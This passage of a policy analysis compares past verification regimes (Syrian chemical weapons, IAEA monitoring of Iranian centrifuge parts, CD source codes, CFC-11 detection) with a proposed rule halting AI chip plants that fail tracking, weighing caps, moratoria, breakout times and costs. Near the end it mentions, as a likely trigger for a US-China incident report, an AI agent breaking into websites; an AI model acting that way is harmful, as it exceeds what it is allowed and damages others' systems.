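The convention's clearest failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 27 production facilities and handed over a large stockpile, but inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its declaration. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the weapons programme.

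Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules because it has so many ordinary uses, including water treatment. It is less deadly than sarin, but Syrian forces could obtain it easily and drop it in barrels. Similarly, if the annex to a chip agreement listed only data-centre processors, gaming GPUs could serve as a less powerful but easier to obtain substitute.

The convention removed all declared stocks and weapons plants while the chemical industry kept running. But it has no provision for closing a civilian plant whose output inspectors cannot verify, and its penalties had little effect on a government willing to lie.

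### Centrifuge parts in Iran

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a thin tube called a rotor, so that the heavier atoms move toward the wall. Some models connect several tubes with flexible joints called bellows, which let the rotor bend slightly without breaking. In Iran's most common model, the tubes are made of an aluminium alloy and the bellows of maraging steel, a very strong steel, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Both parts require high precision, so fewer workshops can make them than can make the rest of the machine.

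Inspectors in Iran could count the centrifuges in declared enrichment plants, but they also needed to know whether Iran was building more for a secret plant. The 2015 nuclear deal therefore provided for 20 years of surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. From January 2016 the IAEA continuously monitored the workshops and equipment that made these parts. A chip agreement would similarly count memory stacks, which are components of AI chips, to help detect chips made at secret plants.

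The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to reduce its compliance a year later and ended it on 23 February 2021, but it let the IAEA's cameras keep running on the condition that the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months and hoped to recover the recordings if Iran returned to the deal, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

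An attack in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, soon disrupted this compromise by damaging a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), inspectors who examined the workshop's four cameras in September found one destroyed and another badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran allowed new cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

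In January 2022 Iran moved its production of centrifuge parts from Karaj to Esfahan. The IAEA reported that inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj before removing the cameras, and had cameras running at the new workshop two days later. This is a good procedure for moving or halting a chip line, because the seals would show whether anyone had used the machines while no cameras were running.

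In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency to remove its monitoring equipment, and inspectors took out 27 cameras and two other devices within days. The agency said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks.

By September the gap had passed 12 weeks. The IAEA said it would now need all of Iran's production records, extra inspections and proof that the sealed recordings were complete. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the number of centrifuges. The problem follows from a simple balance:

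missing rotors = rotors at the start + rotors made − rotors broken − rotors found

Inspectors could still find the rotors in declared plants, which held more than 20,000 centrifuges by mid-2025. But with the cameras gone, they had only Iran's statements about how many rotors its workshops had made and how many had broken. Centrifuges break often, so a false failure count would not look suspicious. A later inspection could not recover either figure, since an empty workshop looks the same whether it has made 1,000 rotors or 2,000.

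The IAEA concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors and bellows and would not be able to restore it. Money was not the obstacle, since the agency estimated the total cost of monitoring the nuclear deal and Iran's additional inspection agreement at €10.4 million a year.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Satellite images showed two destroyed buildings at Karaj and damage to workshops in Tehran and Esfahan. Rauf (2025) points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the strikes also hurt verification. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The strikes that Article XII of the draft allows as a last resort could likewise leave a damaged fab and no inspectors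 to count what survived.

In September 2025 the UN restored six older resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot tell whether Iran is obeying them. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, the IAEA could give no information about the number of centrifuges or whether Iran had stopped making them.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again in February 2026, and Karaj was among the targets, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington. Its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild production.

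In mid-November 2026, IAEA inspectors still had no access to the bombed plants. The agency did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was, though Iran had declared it the day before the first attacks, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

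The 2015 Iran nuclear deal did not require the workshops to halt production when the cameras stopped. If it had, any rotor made after February 2021 would have been a violation in itself. That would have given other governments an earlier and clearer reason to act, but it would not have made Iran comply or shown inspectors what the workshops were doing.

A chip agreement would have less time to close a gap than nuclear safeguards do. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within a month (IAEA, 2026). In that time, a fab could make 400,000 AI chips, and 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a prohibited training run in 11.7 days.

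Inspectors could, however, use chip identifiers and foreign memory suppliers' records to partly reconstruct a count of the chips made at TSMC. China's domestic supply chain would be more like Iran's, because one government would control all the plants that held records.

### Codes on compact discs

In the early 1990s, Chinese factories pressed large numbers of pirated CDs, many of them for export. The Office of the US Trade Representative counted 29 plants in 1995. Together they could make 75 million discs a year, while the domestic market was about 5 million. The same press can make both licensed and pirated albums, so neither the building nor the machine proves a violation.

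The recording industry's international federation, IFPI, and the electronics company Philips introduced source identification codes in 1994. One code identifies the laser machine that makes the master disc. The other is engraved in the mould and appears on every disc pressed from it. Anyone who buys a disc at a market stall can trace it to a factory, but the codes do not show how many discs that factory made.

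Pirates can grind the identifying code off a disc mould, so IFPI collected sample discs from known plants and compared the microscopic marks that each mould leaves. Chip inspectors could keep reference samples from each fab for the same purpose, in case someone tampered with the identifiers.

The United States threatened to put 100 percent tariffs on about $1 billion of Chinese goods, and in February 1995 the two governments reached an agreement. China closed seven plants around that time and promised to introduce the codes. A year later, American officials complained that most of the seven had reopened and that piracy continued. They threatened tariffs on a larger list of goods, and a second agreement followed in June 1996.

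By then China had closed 15 plants, roughly half of those known. The two totals may overlap, since some plants closed, reopened and closed again. China also posted officials in the remaining plants around the clock, stopped approving new ones and restricted imports of presses. The officials' independence was doubtful, because they worked for the Chinese government and some plants had owners with ties to local authorities or the army.

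The stated reason for the closures was piracy, so the authorities needed evidence of illegal copying. They kept finding new production lines. Guangdong province offered informants 300,000 yuan, then about $36,000, for reporting a secret line. By early 1998 the US Trade Representative had counted 64 closed lines, some in plants that had several lines.

Exports of pirated discs from mainland China fell sharply, but much of the production moved to Hong Kong and Macau, and smugglers brought discs back into the mainland. Industry groups estimated that most of the music and films sold in mainland China were still pirated years later. Those groups had an interest in high estimates, but the governments of Hong Kong and Macau both passed laws against the new factories, which is separate evidence that production had moved there.

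Hong Kong's 1998 disc law is probably the closest precedent for the halt rule. A disc manufacturer must have a licence and mark its code on every disc, so pressing unmarked discs is an offence even if the music is legal. Customs officers no longer have to prove piracy before they can act. Malaysia and Taiwan adopted similar laws over the next three years.

Disc production could move easily because a production line cost around a million dollars and fitted in a large room. A leading-edge fab costs thousands of times as much and takes years to build, so production halted in one country would not move to a neighbouring one within months. The disc laws also soon became much less useful, because by the early 2000s people could copy music on home computers or download it.

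### Ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required developed countries to phase them out by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

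Every government reports its production, imports and exports once a year. The protocol does not station inspectors in factories. If a country misses a target, a committee of members first asks for an explanation and a plan, and offers help. The members can suspend a country's rights under the protocol, but they have usually preferred to pay for a solution. When Russia failed to stop production in 1996, foreign donors paid its factories to close, and they did so by the end of 2000.

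China received similar help. In 1999 a fund financed by richer countries agreed to pay $150 million to close China's CFC factories gradually. China announced in 2007 that it had ended production more than two years early, except for small amounts for exempt uses such as asthma inhalers.

The protocol also bans trade with non-members in CFCs and some products that contain them. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was important in getting countries to join, since a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and markets. Every UN member has now joined. The draft's export limits follow the same logic, but a country cut off from AI chips would have no replacement to buy, whereas companies had found replacements for CFCs by the time the bans took full effect.

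In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that someone was apparently making CFC-11 again. The gas, used mainly for blowing foam, had been disappearing from the atmosphere at a steady rate, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, although governments were reporting almost no production.

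Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the source to eastern China. Emissions there had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

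That accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Many regions had no station near enough to detect emissions, so the rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries. Production must have been much larger than emissions, since most of the gas stays in the foam for years.

China inspected more than 1,000 foam companies in 2018 but at first seized only tens of tonnes of CFC-11. It also placed supervisors in plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the chemical from which CFC-11 is made. These plants produce it legally, as a by-product or as an ingredient for other chemicals, and illegal CFC-11 producers had used them as a source. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the owner of a foam company for ten months for using CFC-11.

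Emissions from eastern China were back to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the level before the increase. Global emissions that year were about 18,000 tonnes lower than the average for 2014 to 2018. Outsiders had found a violation that no government had reported, and production fell within about a year of publication. But the first report came roughly five years after the increase began.

The method worked because CFC-11 escapes into the air, stays there for around 50 years and has no natural source. Finished AI chips emit nothing, though fabs release small amounts of the fluorinated gases they use to etch wafers and clean machines, and atmospheric stations can measure some of these. But factories that make screens release similar gases, and producing a wafer of phone processors leaves the same trace as producing a wafer of AI chips. Most modern fabs also destroy much of the gas before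 it reaches the air.

### How chip plants compare

The table uses the number of sites and the conditions at the time each control applied. For chips, the value of output assumes a fab that supplies 400,000 AI chips a month at the draft's price for an H100.

| | Chemical industry | Iranian centrifuge parts | CDs in China | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 97 weapons plants; nearly 5,000 civilian sites open to inspection | A few known workshops | 29 known plants in 1995 | Dozens of legal producers, later an unknown number of illegal ones | Fewer than 20 leading fabs, plus memory and packaging plants |
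| Visibility | Large plants visible, weapons work often not | Low; workshops fit in ordinary buildings or tunnels | Low, but buyers can examine the discs | Plants hard to find, gas measurable in the air | Large fabs visible, small lines and finished dies hard to find |
| Substitutes | Many for civilian uses | None for this route to enrichment | Licensed discs, later downloads | Available by the 1990s | None at comparable performance |
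| Value of continued output | High for civilian chemicals, low for weapons | Mainly strategic | Modest; discs cost little to press | Modest | About $12.4 billion a month from one large fab |
| Speed of technical change | Slow | Moderate | Fast | Slow | Very fast |

The number of sites is the most encouraging similarity. If China could put an official in every disc plant, an international body could put inspectors in every leading fab, where monitoring would be much more valuable. The Iranian and CFC cases also support counting memory stacks, which a secret AI chip producer would need just as a secret centrifuge producer needs rotors and a secret CFC-11 producer needs carbon tetrachloride.

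Chips differ from CFCs in how much a government or company would lose by complying. China agreed to close its CFC factories in return for $150 million, which is about the value of nine hours of output from the fab in the table. A fund could cover a plant's maintenance during a halt, but it would be unlikely to replace the lost sales. Customers also could not switch to another product, as refrigerator makers did. Governments would therefore need a much stronger reason to enforce a halt on chips than they needed for CFCs.

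Whether the state runs the production also matters more than the number of sites. Illegal disc and CFC producers were mostly private businesses, and production fell once Beijing acted against them, even though some disc production moved abroad. In Iran and Syria the government was withholding the information, and neither sanctions nor military threats produced a complete count. Either a company or the host government could run a hidden chip line. The government would probably be the inspectors' best ally against a company, but they would have to search without its help if it ran the line itself.

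Copying any of these lists of controlled items too closely would be risky because AI chips change quickly. The chemical schedules have changed little since the 1990s, apart from the addition of Novichok and a few other agents in 2020. Nvidia now introduces a new generation of AI chips about once a year, and a definition based on current memory or packaging might miss a later design. The technical body would need to update the annex at least as often as the industry releases new products.

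These controls also became strict only gradually. The ozone agreement began with a 50 percent cut, and the disc codes came before the laws that made unmarked discs illegal. Baker found the same pattern in nuclear arms control, where the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. The MIRI draft has no such phase-in for chip plants. A year or two of compulsory tracking without the threat of closure would show which plants could meet the standard, although any chips lost during that time would remain unaccounted for.

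## What a halt would gain and cost

Governments that want to keep AI chips out of secret projects could leave every factory open and check only how owners use their chips. They could also go further than the halt rule and cap production or stop it completely. These policies differ in how many chips they allow to exist and how many could escape inspection. The halt rule mainly reduces the number that could escape.

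### Four policies compared

Monitoring chip use alone would cost the least. Inspectors at data centres would use cameras, power meters and network sensors, and could rerun some of an owner's declared computations to check the results. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow network cables. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates data-centre controls as ready to use, but gives its lowest grade to controls built into the chips. This policy's weakness is that inspectors can watch only the chips they know about.

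Combining tracked production with the halt rule closes that gap for new chips. It also requires the most work from inspectors, and it does not limit how many chips a plant may make once its tracking is good enough.

The annual production caps in paragraph 7 of Article VI would keep members from stockpiling declared chips before leaving the agreement, but still let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

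Such a cap could cut AI chip production by about half. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the world's yearly supply very roughly at 5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a combined peak speed of about 10^22 operations per second. At the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations per second for one H100, that is about 10 million H100-equivalents a year. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and each chip lasted five years, replacement would take 4 million a year and a 5 percent expansion another 1 million. The cap would then be 5 million a year, about half of current output. Paragraph 7 does not say how members would divide the cap, and either the United States or China could block it.

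Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis proposed the production moratorium in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They argued that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, and cited forecasts that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was making new AI chips, without having to tell permitted computations from prohibited ones. The three also suggested that one government could impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that this possibility might push rivals to cooperate. They did not explain how a government would impose it, but it would presumably have to cut off a rival's supplies or attack its fabs.

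According to the July 2025 proposal, the moratorium works better the sooner it starts. If capacity grew tenfold every two years, it would have more than quadrupled between then and autumn 2026.

| Policy | Monitoring needed | Breakout time | Lost benefits | If a major state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chip use alone | Inspectors or sensors at declared data centres | Shrinks as chips accumulate | Small | Nobody watches its chips |
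| Tracked production with the halt rule | The same, plus tracking at every AI chip plant | Shrinks as declared chips accumulate, but fewer chips are hidden | Output of plants that fail | Its plants keep making untracked chips |
| Annual caps | The same, plus a count of total output | Shrinks slowly or stays level | All chips above the cap | Its share of the world's chips grows every year |
| Production moratorium | Proof that no plant makes AI chips | Stays roughly level | All new chips | It becomes the only producer |

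Breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to break the agreement. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so any calculation has to assume a threshold. A reasonable one is 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. According to them, China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips. If those chips perform like H100s and the government could link all of them without losing speed, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about ten days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take 104 days.

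A moratorium would keep breakout time at ten days but would not lengthen it, because the existing chips would remain. It would become long only if governments also destroyed those chips and dismantled the plants. Scher and colleagues think a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. That seems plausible, since a single fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues still prefer tracking, because they think inspectors can do it and are not convinced that the extra time is worth losing all the chips.

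None of the four policies would achieve much unless both leading AI powers took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. Trade restrictions would help with most countries outside the pause, but not with one that makes its own chips.

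### How many chips a halt would prevent

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips can serve as the starting stock if each chip counts as about one H100-equivalent. That is a simplification, but the yearly supply supports it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. At that rate, the most recent year accounts for 56 percent of all chips ever made, so a supply of 10 million that year implies a total of about 18 million.

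Future growth is harder to estimate. If output stayed at 10 million a year, the stock would reach 50 million in three years. If the stock and output both kept doubling every ten months, the stock would grow about 12-fold (2^3.6) in three years. The table shows both cases in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming that no chips wear out and that other plants do not make up for the halted ones.

| After three years | Total if output stays flat | Total if output doubles every ten months | New chips from untracked plants |
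|---|---|---|---|
| All plants keep running, and 10% of output is untracked | 50 | 243 | 3 to 22 |
| Plants making 10% of output halt | 47 | 220 | 0 |
| All plants halt | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The actual path probably lies between the two columns. Most of the chips made in the next three years will come from plants that already exist or are under construction. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns SK Hynix, who expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 and capacity to double in five years, which is growth of only 15 percent a year. Computing capacity can grow faster because designers get more out of each wafer and AI companies outbid other customers for memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip production is unlikely to slow the growth of the largest training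 runs before 2030, as long as investment continues.

Closing plants that make a tenth of the output would barely slow AI in general. In the fast case, the world would reach 243 million H100-equivalents about six weeks later. Stopping all production would leave the world with a twelfth of the capacity it would otherwise have had. If one chip in ten also failed each year, fewer than 15 million H100-equivalents would be left.

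The last column of the table better shows the halt rule's purpose. Without the rule, untracked plants would add between 3 million and 22 million chips that no inspector had ever seen, and 1,000 of them are enough to complete a prohibited training run in under two weeks. The halt would eliminate this source of chips but reduce total capacity by 6 to 9 percent.

Two other sources of hidden chips would remain. If owners concealed 1 percent of the existing stock, they would have 200,000 chips, which could reach the prohibited training level in about an hour and a half. Chips could also go missing from accepted plants. In the fast case those plants would make 200 million chips in three years, and a loss of one in 100,000 would put 2,000 chips outside the agreement. In the flat case the same loss rate would put 270 chips outside it. A cap on production would therefore help inspectors even if every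 plant had good tracking, because there would be fewer chips to lose.

### What better algorithms take back

A fixed stock of chips becomes more useful over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. They took this from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that it halves every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months (a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor was about 4.

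The table shows how long better algorithms alone would take to make up for the chips that a halt prevents, assuming the fast case for production. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need three years from now to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

| Yearly factor | Gain over three years | Time to make up for a full halt | Time to make up for a 10% halt | Training time on 16 H100s after three years |
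|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6x | 4.2 years | 60 days | 125 days |
| 3 | 27x | 2.3 years | 32 days | 27 days |
| 4 | 64x | 1.8 years | 25 days | 11 days |
| 5.3 | 149x | 1.5 years | 21 days | 5 days |

Today that training run would take 16 H100s two years. The draft's limit on cluster size would therefore have to fall as algorithms improved. If they improved by a factor of 3 each year, the limit after three years would be 0.6 H100-equivalents, less than a single H100. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

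These numbers are hard to reconcile with Barnett, Scher and Abecassis's claim that, under the moratorium, controls on existing chips and on research would help but may not be needed to delay dangerous AI "by decades". Suppose dangerous AI needs 100 times more computation than today's largest training runs. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, they would close that gap in a little over four years with no new chips. For the delay to last 20 years, algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 26 percent a year.

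Progress might slow considerably, because researchers test their ideas in large experiments and would have to compete for a fixed number of chips. But companies could still enlarge their training runs by pooling existing chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. A company that gained control of all of them could train on 2.5 to 10 times as many chips as before. The November draft therefore also limits training runs and restricts research. Without those measures, a production halt would gain a few years at most.

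### Who would pay

Nvidia's data-centre sales were $51.2 billion in the three months to October 2025, a rate of more than $200 billion a year, and have grown since. A halt at plants that supply a tenth of the market would therefore cost more than $20 billion a year in lost sales, and a moratorium would cost more than $200 billion.

Chip designers, rather than factories, would bear most of the direct loss. Epoch AI put spending on AI chip components in 2025 at about $52 billion, roughly what Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter. High-bandwidth memory made up roughly $30 billion of that, most of which went to two South Korean companies, and logic dies made up about $7 billion. So South Korea could lose more factory income than Taiwan, although most of the debate about chip controls concerns TSMC.

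Companies that had planned new data centres would have buildings and power contracts but no chips to install. Meta alone expected to invest between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. But the same companies own most of the existing chips, which would become more valuable, as taxi licences do when a city stops issuing them. New companies, universities and poorer countries own few chips and would pay more to rent them.

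Phone buyers could lose or gain, depending on which plant closed. AI takes up about 12 percent of advanced logic production, so closing an average mixed fab completely would stop about seven times as much production of other chips as of AI chips. Halting an HBM line, however, would ease the shortage that phone and laptop makers now face if the owner could switch the wafers to ordinary memory. Micron, one of the three HBM producers, has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

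The largest loss from a halt is also the hardest to estimate. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Most of these losses would come from the limits on training. People could keep using existing models under the halt rule, but a chip shortage would limit how many people could use them and for what.

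At $1 million per life, far below the figure American agencies use, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $8 × 10^15. By this rough calculation, a halt that cost $20 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly risk of extinction by one in 400,000. Anyone who agrees with Scher and colleagues that a 10 percent risk is realistic will readily accept that a halt could do this. But nobody can measure so small a change in risk, and the same arithmetic would justify a halt at ten times the cost, or almost any other precaution. The calculation also leaves out people who might die because a halt delayed medical research.

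### Objections and replies

One objection to a halt is that the existing stock of chips may already be enough for dangerous work. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total, so they want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, has since strengthened the objection. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, they could get there with chips that are already in data centres or on order. Limits on training would also come too late if a model that could do such research had already been trained. Governments would then have to control how people use the model, and the halt rule would contribute little to that.

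A halt could also reward evasion, since scarcity raises the price of hidden chips. For a private company, the reward is still too small to justify a secret fab. At the draft's price, 1,000 H100s are worth $31 million, while an advanced fab costs billions. Stealing chips from a legal plant would be much more profitable. Governments have strategic motives that do not depend on price, and Scher and colleagues expect some governments to consider secret AI facilities as they come to understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a fab for frontier chips is too large to hide today. The halt rule has an advantage over the moratorium here because it leaves buyers a legal source of chips.

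Critics of surveillance have reason to worry about any body that tracks chips and inspects computers. Barnett and his co-authors acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse them. They reply that the current path is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. Only readers who think superintelligence is near will find that persuasive. A narrower reply works for others. Counting wafers in a few dozen plants reveals almost nothing about private citizens, unlike the tracking of researchers that the draft also envisages. If governments fail to control chips at the factory, they will be more tempted to monitor people's own computers later.

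China's government argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers and sees many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Some American proposals would limit China's progress, but they would limit America's too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wants safety agreements that would probably restrict Chinese AI development to some degree and American capabilities modestly. A halt rule would be easier to defend if it applied the same published standard to plants in Arizona and Shanghai. The vetoes in the draft make equal treatment hard to guarantee, and a halt would do more harm to the country with fewer chips.

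Supporters of a halt must also decide when to start. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes control harder, because chips spread to more owners, governments may build secret sites and someone may train a dangerous model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also urges governments to begin tracking hardware soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner could be safer, because there would be fewer spare chips to allow a sudden jump in capability. His argument is a reason not to pause training while letting chips accumulate. If production were tracked but not capped, the stock could grow twelvefold in three years, and training could jump by that much on the day the agreement ended. A moratorium or a tight cap would avoid most of that jump.

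### Government and company positions in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Officials discussed the details in New York in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks, as Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports.

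The two presidents met again in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage mentions chip plants. The White House scheduled the next exchange for no later than November, as Berkowitz (2026) also notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

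Specialists expect little more than incident reports from these talks. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. McGuire said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. The Brookings article objects to treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

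American and Chinese experts published proposals in September through a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". As The Straits Times describes them, the proposals concern the military use of AI and include no plan to track advanced chips. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

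Trump opposes a general slowdown. The Straits Times reports that he has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and VOA reports that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead. The halt rule would require him to close American plants that failed inspection and to give China a say in when they reopened.

Support for slowing down is stronger inside the AI companies, but it does not extend to chip production. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not specify the tools. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, describes an essay in which Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, capability thresholds and shared standards, all of which apply to models and their developers.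 The article itself calls for verification against covert AI development and eventually for binding rules and an international enforcement body. These measures could one day include plant inspections.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, comes closest to asking when a halt would be justified. One of its five goals for the US-China dialogue is to define the kind of threat from frontier AI that would oblige the two countries to slow down. None of the five goals concerns chip production.
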